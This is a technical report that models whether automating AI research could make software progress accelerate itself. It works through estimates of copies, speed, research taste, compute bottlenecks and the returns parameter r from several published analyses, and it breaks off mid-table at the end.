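| The smarter model is worth a speed-up of | Copies at λ = 0.7 | Copies at λ = 0.55 | Copies at λ = 0.4 |
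|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 1.8× | 2.1× | 2.8× |
| 2× | 2.7× | 3.5× | 5.7× |
| 10× | 27× | 66× | 316× |

The smaller λ is, the more the extra copies get in each other's way, so it takes more of them to match one better researcher. If crowding is severe, intelligence matters more relative to the number of copies.

Forecasters can easily mistake an increase in the number of copies for an equal increase in speed. Davidson estimated that doubling algorithmic efficiency yields about two doublings of parallel labour. Greenblatt then used an exponent of 2 in a calculation that seems to measure labour in speed-equivalents, with λ = 0.7. At that λ, two doublings of copies are equivalent to only 1.4 doublings of speed, so the exponent would be about 40% too high.

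### What a doubling of effective compute is worth

Davidson and Houlden estimated how many doublings of the number of copies would help research as much as doubling the effective compute used to train the model. Small machine-learning experiments suggested about 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggested about 2.5. The two researchers gave the experiments more weight and chose 2, which by itself doubled their estimate of r.

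The figures of 1.7 and 2.5 each include a correction of half a doubling. A model trained with twice as much physical compute is about 1.4 times as large, so it needs more compute to run. The experiments suggest that its output per unit of running compute still doubles about 1.2 times, and the productivity studies suggest 2.0 times. When a better algorithm replaces the extra chips, the model stays the same size and saves that factor of 1.4, which is half a doubling. Adding 0.5 to 1.2 and 2.0 gives 1.7 and 2.5.

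The correction is right only if the evidence already accounts for the compute needed to run the larger model. An experiment that trades training compute against running compute does this automatically, but a study that times people at work with better and worse AI assistants does so only if its results are adjusted afterwards.

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) is an experiment of the first kind. It trained AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing algorithm, on the board game Hex and found a simple rule for trading training compute against compute used during play. This was surprising because playing had seemed to need much less compute than training. The paper's explanation is that search during play only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play across all positions.

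The two kinds of compute can be traded for each other, but AI research is very different from Hex. The paper cautions that its smooth relationships may be peculiar to Hex and its simple rules. AlphaZero can also work out what follows each move from the rules, whereas an AI researcher often has to run an experiment to find out what happens. And extra compute during play deepens one player's search rather than adding a second player. If deeper thought is worth more than a second researcher, treating the extra compute as more copies undervalues the smarter model.

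Results from trials with human workers look very different. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) had 300 professional translators complete 1,800 tasks, with help from one of thirteen language models or from none. For every tenfold increase in a model's training compute, translators finished 12.3% faster, scored 0.18 standard deviations higher and earned 16.1% more per minute. In a second paper of the same title, Merali (2025) ran a similar trial with over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Each year of model progress cut their task time by 8%, and better algorithms accounted for 44% of the gain.

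Taken literally, the translators' extra earnings amount to about 0.06 doublings of output per doubling of training compute, roughly a thirtieth of the 2.0 that Davidson and Houlden attribute to productivity studies. The two figures evidently measure different things. A translator with a better assistant still has to read, check and correct the text, so the model speeds up only part of the job. The gains were also much larger for lower-skilled workers, which suggests that the assistant partly replaced skills the better translators already had. A fully automated researcher has no human colleague to slow it down, so these trials probably understate q by a wide margin, though nobody knows how wide.

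Little evidence therefore supports the choice of 2. The game experiment makes a value well above zero plausible, but the trials neither confirm nor rule out such a value, and choosing 2 specifically is a judgement.

### Fourfold or 2.2-fold

Davidson later checked this judgement against the differences between human researchers. His median assumptions implied that every tenfold increase in effective compute would speed up research fourfold, but his estimate from those differences was only 2.2-fold.

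The second method starts with a survey of researchers at AI companies, carried out for the AI 2027 scenario. The estimated speed-up from replacing a laboratory of median researchers with one of top researchers was 6.25-fold. Greenblatt had estimated that each tenfold increase in effective compute improves an AI's rank among human experts twentyfold. If the median researcher ranks about 1,000th in the world, reaching first place takes about 2.3 tenfold increases. Spreading the 6.25-fold speed-up over them gives a factor of 6.25^(1/2.3), or about 2.2, for each.

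Davidson's first answer was 1.5, based on the survey's figure of 2.5 for replacing the mixed staff of a real laboratory with top researchers. He stopped using that figure after another commenter pointed out that the fair comparison starts from a laboratory of only median researchers.

The speed-ups convert into copy-doublings through the labour exponent, which is 0.3 in Davidson and Houlden's model (a λ of 0.6 multiplied by a labour share of 0.5). A fourfold speed-up per tenfold gain corresponds to about 2.0 copy-doublings per doubling of effective compute, and a 2.2-fold speed-up to about 1.1. This conversion is this report's own calculation, not Davidson's. The mistaken 1.5-fold speed-up would have given 0.6, making a smarter model worth less than running twice as many copies of the old one. That implication seemed wrong to Davidson.

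The gap between 2.0 and 1.1 matters because the threshold for acceleration lies between them. Davidson and Houlden's difficulty exponent of 0.25 applies to software measured in copy-equivalents, which they assume double twice for each doubling of training efficiency. The exponent on training efficiency is therefore 0.5, so a tenfold gain makes further progress 10^0.5, or 3.2, times slower. Progress accelerates only if the same gain makes the researchers more than 3.2 times as productive. A fourfold speed-up is enough, but a 2.2-fold speed-up is not. Replacing 2.0 with 1.1 would lower their median r from 1.2 to about 0.7.

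But the fourfold speed-up reflects everything a developer gets from a tenfold gain, while the 2.2-fold speed-up covers only the improvement in skill. On Greenblatt's scale, the developer also gets more and faster copies.

### How Greenblatt divides a tenfold gain

In an essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt considers what AI systems that already match top human experts would gain from further progress. He expects about six tenfold gains in effective compute in the first year after full automation, if the developer goes as fast as possible. The table shows the skill he expects from each gain, alongside the extra copies and speed.

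| | For each tenfold gain | After six tenfold gains, as he rounds them |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel copies | 3 times as many | from 20,000 to 20 million |
| Speed of each copy | 1.25 times | from 50 to 200 times human speed |
| Skill, by rank in a profession | 20 times better | about 8 factors of ten |
| Skill, in standard deviations | 1.2 | 7.2 |

The starting copies would be about as good as the tenth-best human AI researcher. After six gains, they would be roughly six standard deviations above the best human on his preferred scale. The best person in a profession of two million is about five standard deviations above the median, so the copies would be slightly further above the best human than the best human is above the median.

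The two scales of skill agree fairly well near the top of the human range and diverge above it. Greenblatt thinks the rank scale may be more accurate around the level of the best humans but predicts too little progress beyond that level. For example, he thinks the best Go program a developer could build today would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths.

His estimate of 1.2 standard deviations comes from four sources that give widely different figures. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT, a US university entrance test, by 1.9 on a calculus exam, and by amounts in between on three other tests. The average gain was 1.2, and he estimates that GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times as much effective compute. OpenAI's reasoning models o1-preview, o1 and o3 each did about one standard deviation better than the one before on competitive programming and mathematics, and OpenAI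 said that o3 used ten times the compute of o1.

The other two sources give much higher estimates. People whose brains are one standard deviation larger, or about 12%, score about 0.3 standard deviations higher on IQ tests. Ten times the brain volume is about 20 such steps, which would be worth 6 standard deviations, or 3 if ten times the training compute makes the model only about three times as large. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, improved by about 4 standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute during one training run. Greenblatt distrusts the AlphaGo Zero comparison because progress within a single run can look misleadingly fast, and Go programs as a whole passed through the human range more slowly.

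He also reaches a similar total without using effective compute. If AI systems take two years to progress from the level of a median employee at an AI company to that of its best few researchers, a gap of perhaps three standard deviations, then five years of progress at that rate would add 7.5 standard deviations. The two years are an assumption, so this is a consistency check on the method and not further evidence.

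Greenblatt's division mostly closes the gap in Davidson's cross-check. In Davidson and Houlden's model, tripling the number of copies speeds up research by a factor of 3^0.3, or 1.39, and running them 1.25 times as fast adds a factor of 1.25^0.5, or 1.12. Multiplying these by 2.2 for skill gives about 3.4, which corresponds to 1.8 copy-doublings per doubling of effective compute, close to the original 2. Because 3.4 is just above the 3.2 needed for acceleration, the loop accelerates only slightly on these numbers.

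Skill accounts for nearly two-thirds of that combined effect on a logarithmic scale, but Greenblatt says developers still have reason to pursue other gains, because many algorithmic advances cut costs or raise speed without offering any way to make the model smarter. If researchers worked only on skill, he guesses that each tenfold gain would bring 1.3 or 1.4 standard deviations instead of 1.2. At the 2.2-fold rate, the extra skill would speed up research by 7% to 14%, while the copies and speed given up would have sped it up by 55%.

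The following table lists the estimates. Those that use speed-ups are converted using their own exponents. The required r, measured on training efficiency, is one divided by the number in the last column.

| Estimate | What it includes | Copy-doublings per doubling of training efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Small machine-learning experiments | Quality, with the model's size unchanged | 1.7 |
| Human productivity studies | The same | 2.5 |
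| Davidson and Houlden's choice | The same | 2 |
| Davidson's second method | Skill alone | 1.1 |
| The same with Greenblatt's copies and speed | Skill, copies and speed | 1.8 |
| Greenblatt's earlier formula, λ = 0.7 | Copies and speed | 1.4 |

The rows are not fully independent, because the fourth and fifth both use Greenblatt's guess about skill and the third is a compromise between the first two.

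### Research taste

Taste is a researcher's skill at choosing the right experiments, designing them well and interpreting the results correctly. A researcher with twice the taste learns twice as much from the same experiment. Taste matters more than other skills when chips are scarce, because it increases what the developer learns from each experiment it can run.

The argument that taste could drive an explosion starts from how much human researchers differ. The very best seem to be perhaps ten times better than those at the 90th percentile of their profession, yet the two groups have almost the same brain size, experience and genes. The distribution also shows no sign of a limit. If such small differences produce such large gaps, AI systems that can vary far more in size, training and design should be able to go well beyond the best human.

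The AI Futures Model, which simulates how AI research might speed up after automation, includes a test for a loop driven by taste alone. Such a loop explodes if each doubling of taste takes less time than the one before. In the notation used here, taste grows as A^m and multiplies the pace of research directly, with the number of copies, their speed and the supply of experiments all constant:

growth rate of A = K · A^(m − β)

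Progress accelerates when m exceeds β. Neither λ nor the labour share multiplies m, because better taste adds no crowding and needs no extra experiments. With the β of 0.5 from Davidson and Houlden's medians, taste would have to improve by more than 41% with each doubling of training efficiency, or 3.2-fold with each tenfold gain, for progress to accelerate.

The figures in the argument allow a rough estimate of m. The 90th percentile lies 1.3 standard deviations above the median, and the best person in a field of two million lies about 5 above it, so the tenfold gap in taste between them spans about 3.7. Greenblatt guesses that each tenfold gain in effective compute adds 1.2 standard deviations of skill, so closing the gap takes about 3.1 such gains. Each would improve taste about 2.1-fold, which puts m at about 0.32, well below 0.5. The 2.1 is close to the 2.2 from Davidson's second method,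 but the two estimates aren't independent, because both rely on Greenblatt's guesses about compute and skill.

A loop driven by taste alone would need taste to improve by about 1.9 standard deviations per tenfold gain. Recent language models have shown about 1, while the comparison with human brains suggests 3 or more. So the case for such a loop depends largely on whether AI systems keep improving at the rate of recent models or come to have returns to size more like those of brains. Greenblatt expects some movement towards the brain's higher returns as AI systems become clearly superhuman, but he gives the comparison little weight.

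The gains from taste multiply with those from copies and speed, so the three together can pass the threshold even when none of them would alone, as in the 3.4-fold estimate.

It is also unclear how well developers can train taste, which Greenblatt thinks might be somewhat tricky. He suggests training a model to predict the outcomes of tens of thousands of experiments, more than any human researcher could practise on. The model could then skip experiments whose results it is sure of and choose among the rest by how much it would learn from them. He also suggests that the prospect of better taste might raise the exponent in his earlier formula from 1.0 to about 1.3, equivalent to 1.9 copy-doublings at λ = 0.7.

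### When copies are a poor measure of intelligence

The problem with copy-equivalents is that ordinary researchers, however many, may not match one exceptional researcher, as the comparison between Alec Radford and first-year students suggests. The problem gets worse above the human range, where a mind able to absorb the whole internet may easily find an idea that every human researcher in history has missed.

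Davidson accepts this and replies that the conversion only has to work for small steps. Suppose that one standard deviation of skill speeds up progress 1.5-fold, as much as tripling the number of researchers. A genius who speeds it up tenfold is then between five and six standard deviations above an ordinary researcher and counts as about 500 of them. Even an unlimited number of ordinary researchers might fail to match the genius. But the model also wrongly assumes that adding real copies speeds up research without limit, and Davidson hopes that the two errors roughly cancel. The figure of 500 serves as a measure of skill, and the forecast holds as long as each further standard deviation speeds up research 1.5-fold.

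The reply holds for efficiency gains that go into model quality, but not for gains the developer uses to run more copies, which do run into crowding and perhaps a ceiling. A mathematical model that combines quality and number of copies into one quantity can give the same value to 500 ordinary researchers and a single genius. Using the separate exponents n and q avoids this but requires estimating one more number.

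Nobody knows whether each step keeps its value. Davidson thinks each step may be worth more above the human range, because the smartest researcher in the world has no rivals who have already found the ideas within its reach. He suggests checking whether the gap between the tenth-best researcher and the best is worth more than the survey's comparison implies. Greenblatt finds it plausible that steps become less valuable soon after the human range ends, even though the best AI researchers are much better than median ones.

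A second objection is that comparisons between people may not carry over to machines. People who do well on exams usually have other abilities that help in research, so a standard deviation on an exam is a fair sign of general skill. A language model may gain a standard deviation on a law school entrance test without a similar improvement in research taste. AI systems may also be far ahead of people on some parts of research while only matching them on others, so a single position on the human scale would describe them badly. Both problems affect the 2.2-fold estimate, which assumes that an AI system that moves up the human scale brings the same benefits as a better human expert.

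Accuracy on tests rises only linearly while compute grows exponentially, but this doesn't settle whether software progress can accelerate itself. Greenblatt's estimate has the same form, with each tenfold gain adding about the same number of standard deviations. The loop depends on how much each added step speeds up research. If every step multiplies the pace of research by a constant factor, slow gains in accuracy are compatible with a constant q.

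Smarter models may also need more compute to run. The Chinchilla argument covers improvements in the initial training run, where the model's size stays the same. Other methods improve quality by using more compute when the model runs, for example by letting it reason at length before it answers. If a model needs ten times as many tokens for each task, the developer can run only a tenth as many copies, which slows research by a factor of 10^0.3, or about two, in Davidson and Houlden's model. The smarter model is worth using only if its higher quality speeds up research by more than that. A developer could reduce the slowdown by using the smarter model only for the hardest decisions and a faster model that needs less compute for everything else, which Greenblatt thinks may come close to having one model that is both fast and smart.

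## Experiments and training runs that need compute

Besides the chips they run on, AI researchers need chips to test ideas by training small models and, eventually, to use the best ideas in a full-scale training run. Cunningham and colleagues list compute for experiments, running models and training as separate possible bottlenecks. The conditions derived so far for copies, speed and quality cover only the compute that runs the researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* has the same restriction, and states that its condition does not show when a shortage of compute for experiments or training could prevent an explosion.

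### The labour share

The simplest way to add experiments is to give labour L and experimental compute C a weight each:

research effort = L^α · C^(1−α)

Economists call this form Cobb-Douglas. If the labour share α is 0.5, doubling labour while the chips stay the same raises research effort by 41%. Raising effort to the power λ as before, with N copies thinking at speed s, gives

growth rate of A = K · A^(−β) · N^(λα) · s^α

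where the constant K includes the fixed compute. The exponent on speed falls from 1 to α because faster thinking alone doesn't shorten the experiments. The general condition becomes

**α(λn + v + q) > β**

At Davidson and Houlden's medians (α = 0.5, λ = 0.6, β = 0.25), using efficiency gains to run more copies gives an exponent of 0.3, and using them to run copies faster gives 0.5. Dividing by β gives 1.2 for copies and 2.0 for speed. Both are above 1, so progress accelerates either way, but only slightly for copies. Each doubling of A takes 97% as long as the one before with copies, compared with 84% with speed. The 2.0 assumes that one doubling of A yields one doubling of speed. In Davidson and Houlden's units, a doubling of speed counts as 1.67 doublings of software and involves 1.67 times the difficulty, which brings the ratio back to 1.2.

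In an example with 30 times as many researchers working at 30 times the speed, the extra copies speed up progress 2.8-fold and the extra speed 5.5-fold, for a combined speed-up of 15-fold. If the whole 900-fold increase in labour went into copies, the speed-up would be 7.7-fold, and if it all went into speed, it would be 30-fold. If labour were the only input, the original mix of copies and speed would speed up progress 231-fold.

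Surveys of AI researchers, converted to software progress, gave speed-ups of 10, 21 and 28 for the same scenario, so 15 is reasonable. But Davidson and Houlden use a median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems may already have found the easiest improvements by then.

Their α of 0.5 is an assumption. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses 0.7 for research across the economy, because wages make up about 70% of US spending on research and development. AI developers spend a much larger share of their budgets on chips. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives compute a weight of about two-thirds, which leaves one-third for labour. Researchers interviewed for the AI 2027 scenario thought that a tenfold cut in their compute would slow them by 40%, which implies a compute exponent of 0.22 and an α of 0.78. Their answer probably understates the importance of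 compute, because a researcher who loses chips can still learn from the experiments of colleagues elsewhere who keep theirs.

The table holds λ at 0.6 and β at 0.25.

| α | Source of α | Copies: λα/β | Speed: α/β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | 1.7 | 2.8 |
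| 0.78 | Survey answers on a tenfold cut in compute | 1.9 | 3.1 |

A loop that runs on copies needs r = λ/β to be above 1/α, which is 2 when α is 0.5 and 3 when α is one-third.

### Where the parallelism penalty belongs

Davidson and Houlden apply λ to labour and compute together in the equation behind their simulations, but only to the number of copies in the formula that gives the 15-fold speed-up. The exponent on copies is λα in both, so their r is 1.2 either way. The exponents on speed and on compute are 0.3 each when λ covers everything and 0.5 each when it covers only copies. With the simulation equation, the speed-up would be 7.7-fold instead of 15-fold, because that equation counts faster thinking as extra staff.

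The earlier argument about speed shows how to combine the two. A laboratory with twice the staff and twice the chips duplicates some of its experiments as well as some of its thinking, so it should gain a factor of 2^λ. A laboratory whose thinking and experiments both run twice as fast should still gain a factor of exactly 2. With M experiments running side by side, each at speed u, the formula that fits both cases is

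growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · (N^α · M^(1−α))^λ · s^α · u^(1−α)

The exponent on faster thinking is therefore still α, as in the 15-fold calculation, while the exponent on extra parallel experiments is λ(1−α), as in the simulation equation. At the medians, λ(1−α) is 0.3. The difference matters only if the supply of experiments grows.

### When extra labour stops helping

Cobb-Douglas implies that, with enough labour, research can go as fast as one likes on a fixed number of chips. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other, and Cobb-Douglas sets it to 1. If σ is above 1, good reasoning can largely replace experiments. If σ is below 1, labour and compute are complements, and the scarcer one limits progress. At σ = 0, they are strict complements. For example, if every idea needs one test and the chips can run a thousand tests a month, a laboratory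 that already has a thousand ideas a month gains nothing from more researchers.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the condition for each case. When all gains go into copies and the compute for experiments is fixed, the condition in the notation used here is as follows.

| σ | Progress accelerates without end when | Required r |
|---|---|---|
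| Above 1 | λ > β | 1 |
| Equal to 1 | λα > β | 1/α |
| Below 1 | β < 0 | No value is enough |

If β were negative, research would get easier as it advances, and human researchers alone could set off an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

These conditions describe the long run, and a loop could go a long way before it got there. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) works out how far, using the standard formula for inputs with a constant elasticity of substitution:

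pace = (½ · C^ρ + ½ · L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

If ρ is negative and C stays at 1, the pace approaches a ceiling of 2^(−1/ρ) as L grows without limit. Epoch AI cited an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity σ in US manufacturing, and argued that complementarity of that strength would stop a software-only explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. That elasticity corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and a ceiling of about six times today's pace.

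The last two columns below show what the formula implies for acceleration at Davidson and Houlden's values of λ and β. As labour grows, its weight in research falls from its initial 0.5. Copies stop accelerating progress once that weight drops below β/λ, or 0.42, and speed stops accelerating it once the weight drops below β, or 0.25.

| ρ | σ | Highest possible pace | Copies accelerate progress until labour has grown | Speed accelerates progress until labour has grown |
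|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2× | 1.4× | 3× |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 6× | 2.3× | 16× |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32× | 5.4× | 243× |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024× | 29× | 59,000× |
| 0 | 1 | No limit | No limit | No limit |

Labour here is already adjusted for crowding, so 30 copies at 30 times the speed increase it 231-fold. If ρ is −0.2, that first increase alone would put a loop that uses efficiency gains to run more copies well past the point where it starts to slow down. A loop that uses them to run copies faster would be almost exactly at that point.

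Forethought thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and concludes that compute is unlikely to block an explosion in its early stages. This is right about the speed of progress, which would still be about ten times today's if ρ were −0.2 and labour increased a thousandfold. But it is too optimistic about acceleration, which depends on the effect of the next doubling of labour and would end long before labour had grown that much.

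Forethought gives several reasons for not using the manufacturing figures as they stand:

- Most estimates come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by only about a factor of two, while an explosion would change it by several factors of ten.
- The estimates cover extra workers, and contain nothing about workers who become smarter or faster.
- Long-run estimates of ρ are closer to 0, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise production around whatever is plentiful. Fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks.
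- Research has several routes to better AI, and an explosion needs only one of them to work without heavy use of compute.

Forethought also considers a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, after talking to AI researchers about what unlimited labour could do. With unlimited labour, researchers could run smaller experiments, design them better, stop failing ones early and optimise every part of the code. This is a judgement, but it is about AI research directly, and factories have no obvious equivalent of running smaller experiments.

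The ceiling is also sensitive to the weights, which the calculation sets to one half without evidence. At a ρ of −0.2, a compute weight of 0.3 raises the ceiling from 32 to about 410 times today's pace, and a weight of two-thirds lowers it to about 8. Applied to a laboratory with today's chips and one slow researcher, the same formula with equal weights would imply that progress can never exceed 32 times that researcher's pace, a limit that existing laboratories may well exceed already. To give a sensible answer, the calculation needs an estimate of how short of labour laboratories are today.

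### Evidence from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ for AI research itself. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and a company that can easily substitute compute for researchers should respond by using a lot more compute per employee. The size of that response is an estimate of σ.

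In the first version, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute is associated with 2.58% more research compute per employee, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. The second version assumes that research needs experiments close in size to the largest models, so it measures research compute by how many such experiments it could run. These experiments have become more expensive because frontier models have grown faster than chips have become cheaper. In this version, the estimate of σ falls from 2.58 to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make labour and experiments strict complements.

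Allowing for errors in the data widens the 95% ranges considerably, to roughly 1.3 to 3.9 for the first version and anything up to 0.7 for the second, but they still don't overlap. The answer depends almost entirely on whether an experiment has to grow with the frontier.

The data are too weak to settle that question. The headcounts don't separate research staff from everyone else, many wages come from job advertisements and salary websites, and Whitfill and Wu had to guess which chips each company was using. Most importantly, their only reported figure for research compute was from OpenAI in 2024, when it spent a third as much on research compute as on training. They applied that ratio to every company and year.

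This assumption especially weakens the second version. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of frontier-sized experiments never changes in the data, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge. Training compute also appears on both sides of the regression, so the estimate of σ depends only on how headcount moved with relative prices. A finding of strict complements from such data is weak evidence. The first version has better data, but Whitfill and Wu point out that if it were the right model, adding training compute should not have changed its result.

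### Experiments that get cheaper

The analysis so far assumes that a fixed supply of chips means a fixed supply of experiments. Forethought objects that research uses experiments, and that better software reduces the compute each one needs. If an algorithm needs half as much compute to reach a given performance, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at that level.

Suppose that each doubling of efficiency multiplies the number of copies by 2^n and the number of experiments by 2^e. With λ applied to both inputs,

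growth rate of A = K · A^(λ(αn + (1−α)e) − β)

If n and e are both 1, the exponent is λ − β and the condition is again r > 1. The labour share and σ drop out because doubling both inputs doubles research effort, however poorly one substitutes for the other. Compute bottlenecks therefore raise the required r only to the extent that the compute needed per experiment falls more slowly than the compute needed per copy.

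The next table shows by how much, for n = 1 and α = 0.5. With complements, the slower-growing input eventually sets the pace.

| Doublings of experiments per doubling of efficiency (e) | Required r, substitutes (σ above 1) | Required r, Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1) | Required r, complements (σ below 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.33 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1.6 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | No value is enough |

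Whether e is close to 1 depends on the experiment. Testing a new architecture on a small model of fixed quality takes proportionally less compute as training efficiency improves. Experiments that mostly run models, such as generating synthetic data and checking whether it helps, take less compute as runtime efficiency improves. A full-scale training run takes as much compute as before if the developer spends its whole budget on the best model it can train. So does an experiment that must use, say, 1% of the compute of a frontier run. Whitfill and Wu observe that better algorithms increase effective research compute and effective training compute equally, so the number of such experiments a developer can run stays the same.

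Forethought gives two replies to sceptics who think only near-frontier experiments count. The first is that researchers may learn to extrapolate from smaller and smaller tests. The second is that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed over the past ten years, even though the number of near-frontier experiments has fallen because the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute. This historical argument is strong against the view that research labour and near-frontier experiments are strict complements. It is weaker against a milder dependence on those experiments, because the research workforce grew enormously over the same years and could have made up for the decline.

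Extrapolating from small experiments helps meet the condition for self-acceleration only if researchers keep getting better at it. Whitfill and Wu include a factor for extrapolation, so a laboratory that can learn from runs a thousandth of the full size gets a thousand times as many useful experiments. A constant factor, even a large one, leaves the condition unchanged. If AI researchers get better at extrapolating as A rises, the factor grows, which has the same effect as a higher e. Research taste that improves with A has a similar effect.

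A developer can also reduce the compute that frontier experiments need by keeping the frontier fixed. It would train models of the same quality with less and less compute, and use the compute this frees for more copies and more experiments. At the medians, with β equal to 0.5 per doubling of training efficiency, this gives an exponent of 0.45 to 0.6, depending on whether n is 0.5 or 1. Using the same gain for a smarter model, equivalent to two doublings of copies, gives 0.6. The two uses give similar exponents under Cobb-Douglas. With strict complements, experiments that need less compute would keep the loop going, whereas extra intelligence would help only through better choice of experiments.

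Moving chips from AI researchers to experiments helps much less. If half the chips run AI researchers, moving nearly all of those to experiments would at most double the number of experiments, and this could be done only once.

If software kept reducing the compute that an experiment needs, the true price of experiments fell faster than the price of chips, and companies responded less to each 1% fall than the first regression suggests. Assuming that efficiency doubled every eight months lowers the estimate of σ from 2.58 to about 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. Labour and compute then look like mild complements, which matters little if the compute needed per experiment falls as fast as the compute needed per copy, but a lot if it doesn't.

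### Feedback through other sectors

The supply of experiments could also grow because AI systems improve chips or because richer companies buy more of them. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model research in several sectors and identify two loops that strengthen each other. In the technological loop, progress and automation in one sector make research in the others more productive. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

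With only software and chips, the technological part of that comparison is easy to write out. Let a be the number of software doublings that each doubling of software sustains by itself, λα/β in the Cobb-Douglas case, and let b be the same number for chips. Let c be the number of software doublings that a doubling of chips sustains, and d the number of chip doublings that a doubling of software sustains. If neither sector can accelerate alone, so that a and b are both below 1, the two accelerate together when

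c · d > (1 − a) · (1 − b)

If α is one-third, a is 0.8, so software progress on its own would slow down. The same values give c = λ(1−α)/β = 1.6. Even if b is zero, software progress accelerates as long as d exceeds 0.125, meaning that each doubling of software leads to more than about 9% more compute for experiments.

In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues based on recent trends in AI progress, growth becomes infinite within six years when software research is fully automated, along with only 5% of research in other sectors. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if tasks are automated fast enough.

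This threshold is lower because the loop no longer runs on a fixed stock of chips. But this loop has to wait for factories, so the software loop alone could matter more in the first year or two. The threshold falls only if the additional chips come from the loop itself. If compute grows at a constant exponential rate regardless of what happens to software, progress is faster but the threshold doesn't change.

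### Spending gains on shorter training runs

Copies become smarter only when the developer trains a new model, and a frontier training run can take three months or more. If research became ten times as fast and the developer wanted to train new models ten times as often, a three-month run would have to finish in about nine days. With the same chips, the shorter run would use a tenth of the compute, so the developer would need 3.3 doublings of training efficiency just to produce a model as good as the longer run's.

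Davidson and Houlden account for training time by requiring it to halve whenever the pace of software progress doubles. If the pace would otherwise double after N doublings of software, it now doubles after N + 1, because one doubling goes to shortening the run. They take N to be about 5 in a typical explosion, so acceleration becomes roughly a sixth slower. Their derivation drops a minus sign, but the final formula is right on their assumptions. If progress is slowing, the developer can let training runs get longer, which makes the slowdown gentler.

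The N + 1 rule is slightly too favourable. The doubling spent on a shorter run does nothing for the AI workforce, but it still uses up an idea and makes the next one harder to find. If labour grows with A divided by the pace of progress g, then

g = K · (A/g)^(λα) · A^(−β), and so g rises as A^((λα − β)/(1 + λα))

When λα is 0.3, it takes 1.3 times as many software doublings as before for the pace to double, so 5 doublings become 6.5. At Davidson and Houlden's median r of 1.2, the number of software doublings needed, N, rises from 20 to 26 instead of to 21.

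In both versions, the sign of λα − β still decides whether progress accelerates, so retraining doesn't change the required r. It also changes the simulated results very little. The probability of at least three years of AI progress in one year is 57% with retraining and 56% without, and for ten years the figures are 19% and 17%. These small increases are within the range expected from random sampling, and the gentler slowdown in runs where r falls below 1 may also contribute.

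## The published estimates worked through step by step

Two published calculations of r start from growth data and reach a conclusion about whether AI software progress would accelerate itself. Davidson and Houlden adjust a figure for computer vision five times and get 1.2. Ryan Greenblatt and a commenter called Deep use growth rates for language models and get answers ranging from 0.90 to 1.8. In both cases, the conclusion depends mostly on how many extra copies a smarter model is worth.

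### From 1.4 to 1.2

Davidson and Houlden start with computer vision, where training efficiency doubled 1.4 times each time the number of researchers doubled. They double this figure to 2.8 because a better training algorithm can also produce a smarter model, which they count as equal to doubling the number of copies twice.

The computer vision figure covers only the main training run. Fine-tuning, prompting and the software around a model also improve its capabilities, and OpenAI used such techniques to build its reasoning model o1. Davidson guessed that these improvements multiply r by between 1 and 2. The paper uses 1.45, which brings r to about 4.

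The other three adjustments lower r. Human researchers got more compute for experiments every year, but the AI researchers in this scenario do not. Davidson and Houlden cut r for this only from 4 to 3, because they think the most important experiments are about as large as a frontier training run, and growth in compute has not allowed more of those.

Larger computers also let researchers find ideas that work only at the new scale. To estimate how much this helped, Davidson and Houlden compare two measurements of progress in image classification. Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled every 9 months. OpenAI measured only the compute needed to reach one fixed level of performance and found a doubling time of 16 months. Davidson and Houlden attribute the difference to growing hardware and multiply 3 by 9/16, which gives 1.7.

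Finally, they expect returns to get worse as software improves. They assume software is about ten factors of ten from its limits and that r falls linearly to zero over that distance, losing 0.17 per factor of ten. Three factors of ten of improvement before 2030 would lower r by 0.5, to 1.2. In an earlier version of the calculation, Davidson counted six factors of ten, which would lower r by 1.02, to 0.7. He then cut the reduction to about 0.5, arguing that gains made after the main training run would soften the decline.

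The final range runs from 0.4 to 3.6, a factor of three either side of 1.2, with probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. About 58% of the probability lies above 1, which matches the stated chance of roughly 60% that progress accelerates.

### Where the result falls below 1

The next table repeats the calculation with two lower values for a smarter model. The value of 1.1 comes from Davidson's cross-check against differences between human researchers. A value of 1 means that a smarter model is worth only as much as doubling the number of copies of the old one. The columns for these lower values are original calculations. Their last step subtracts 30% of r instead of 0.5, because the straight-line rule removes the same share of r whatever its starting value.

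| Step | Change | Smarter model worth 2 doublings | Worth 1.1 | Worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision data | | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
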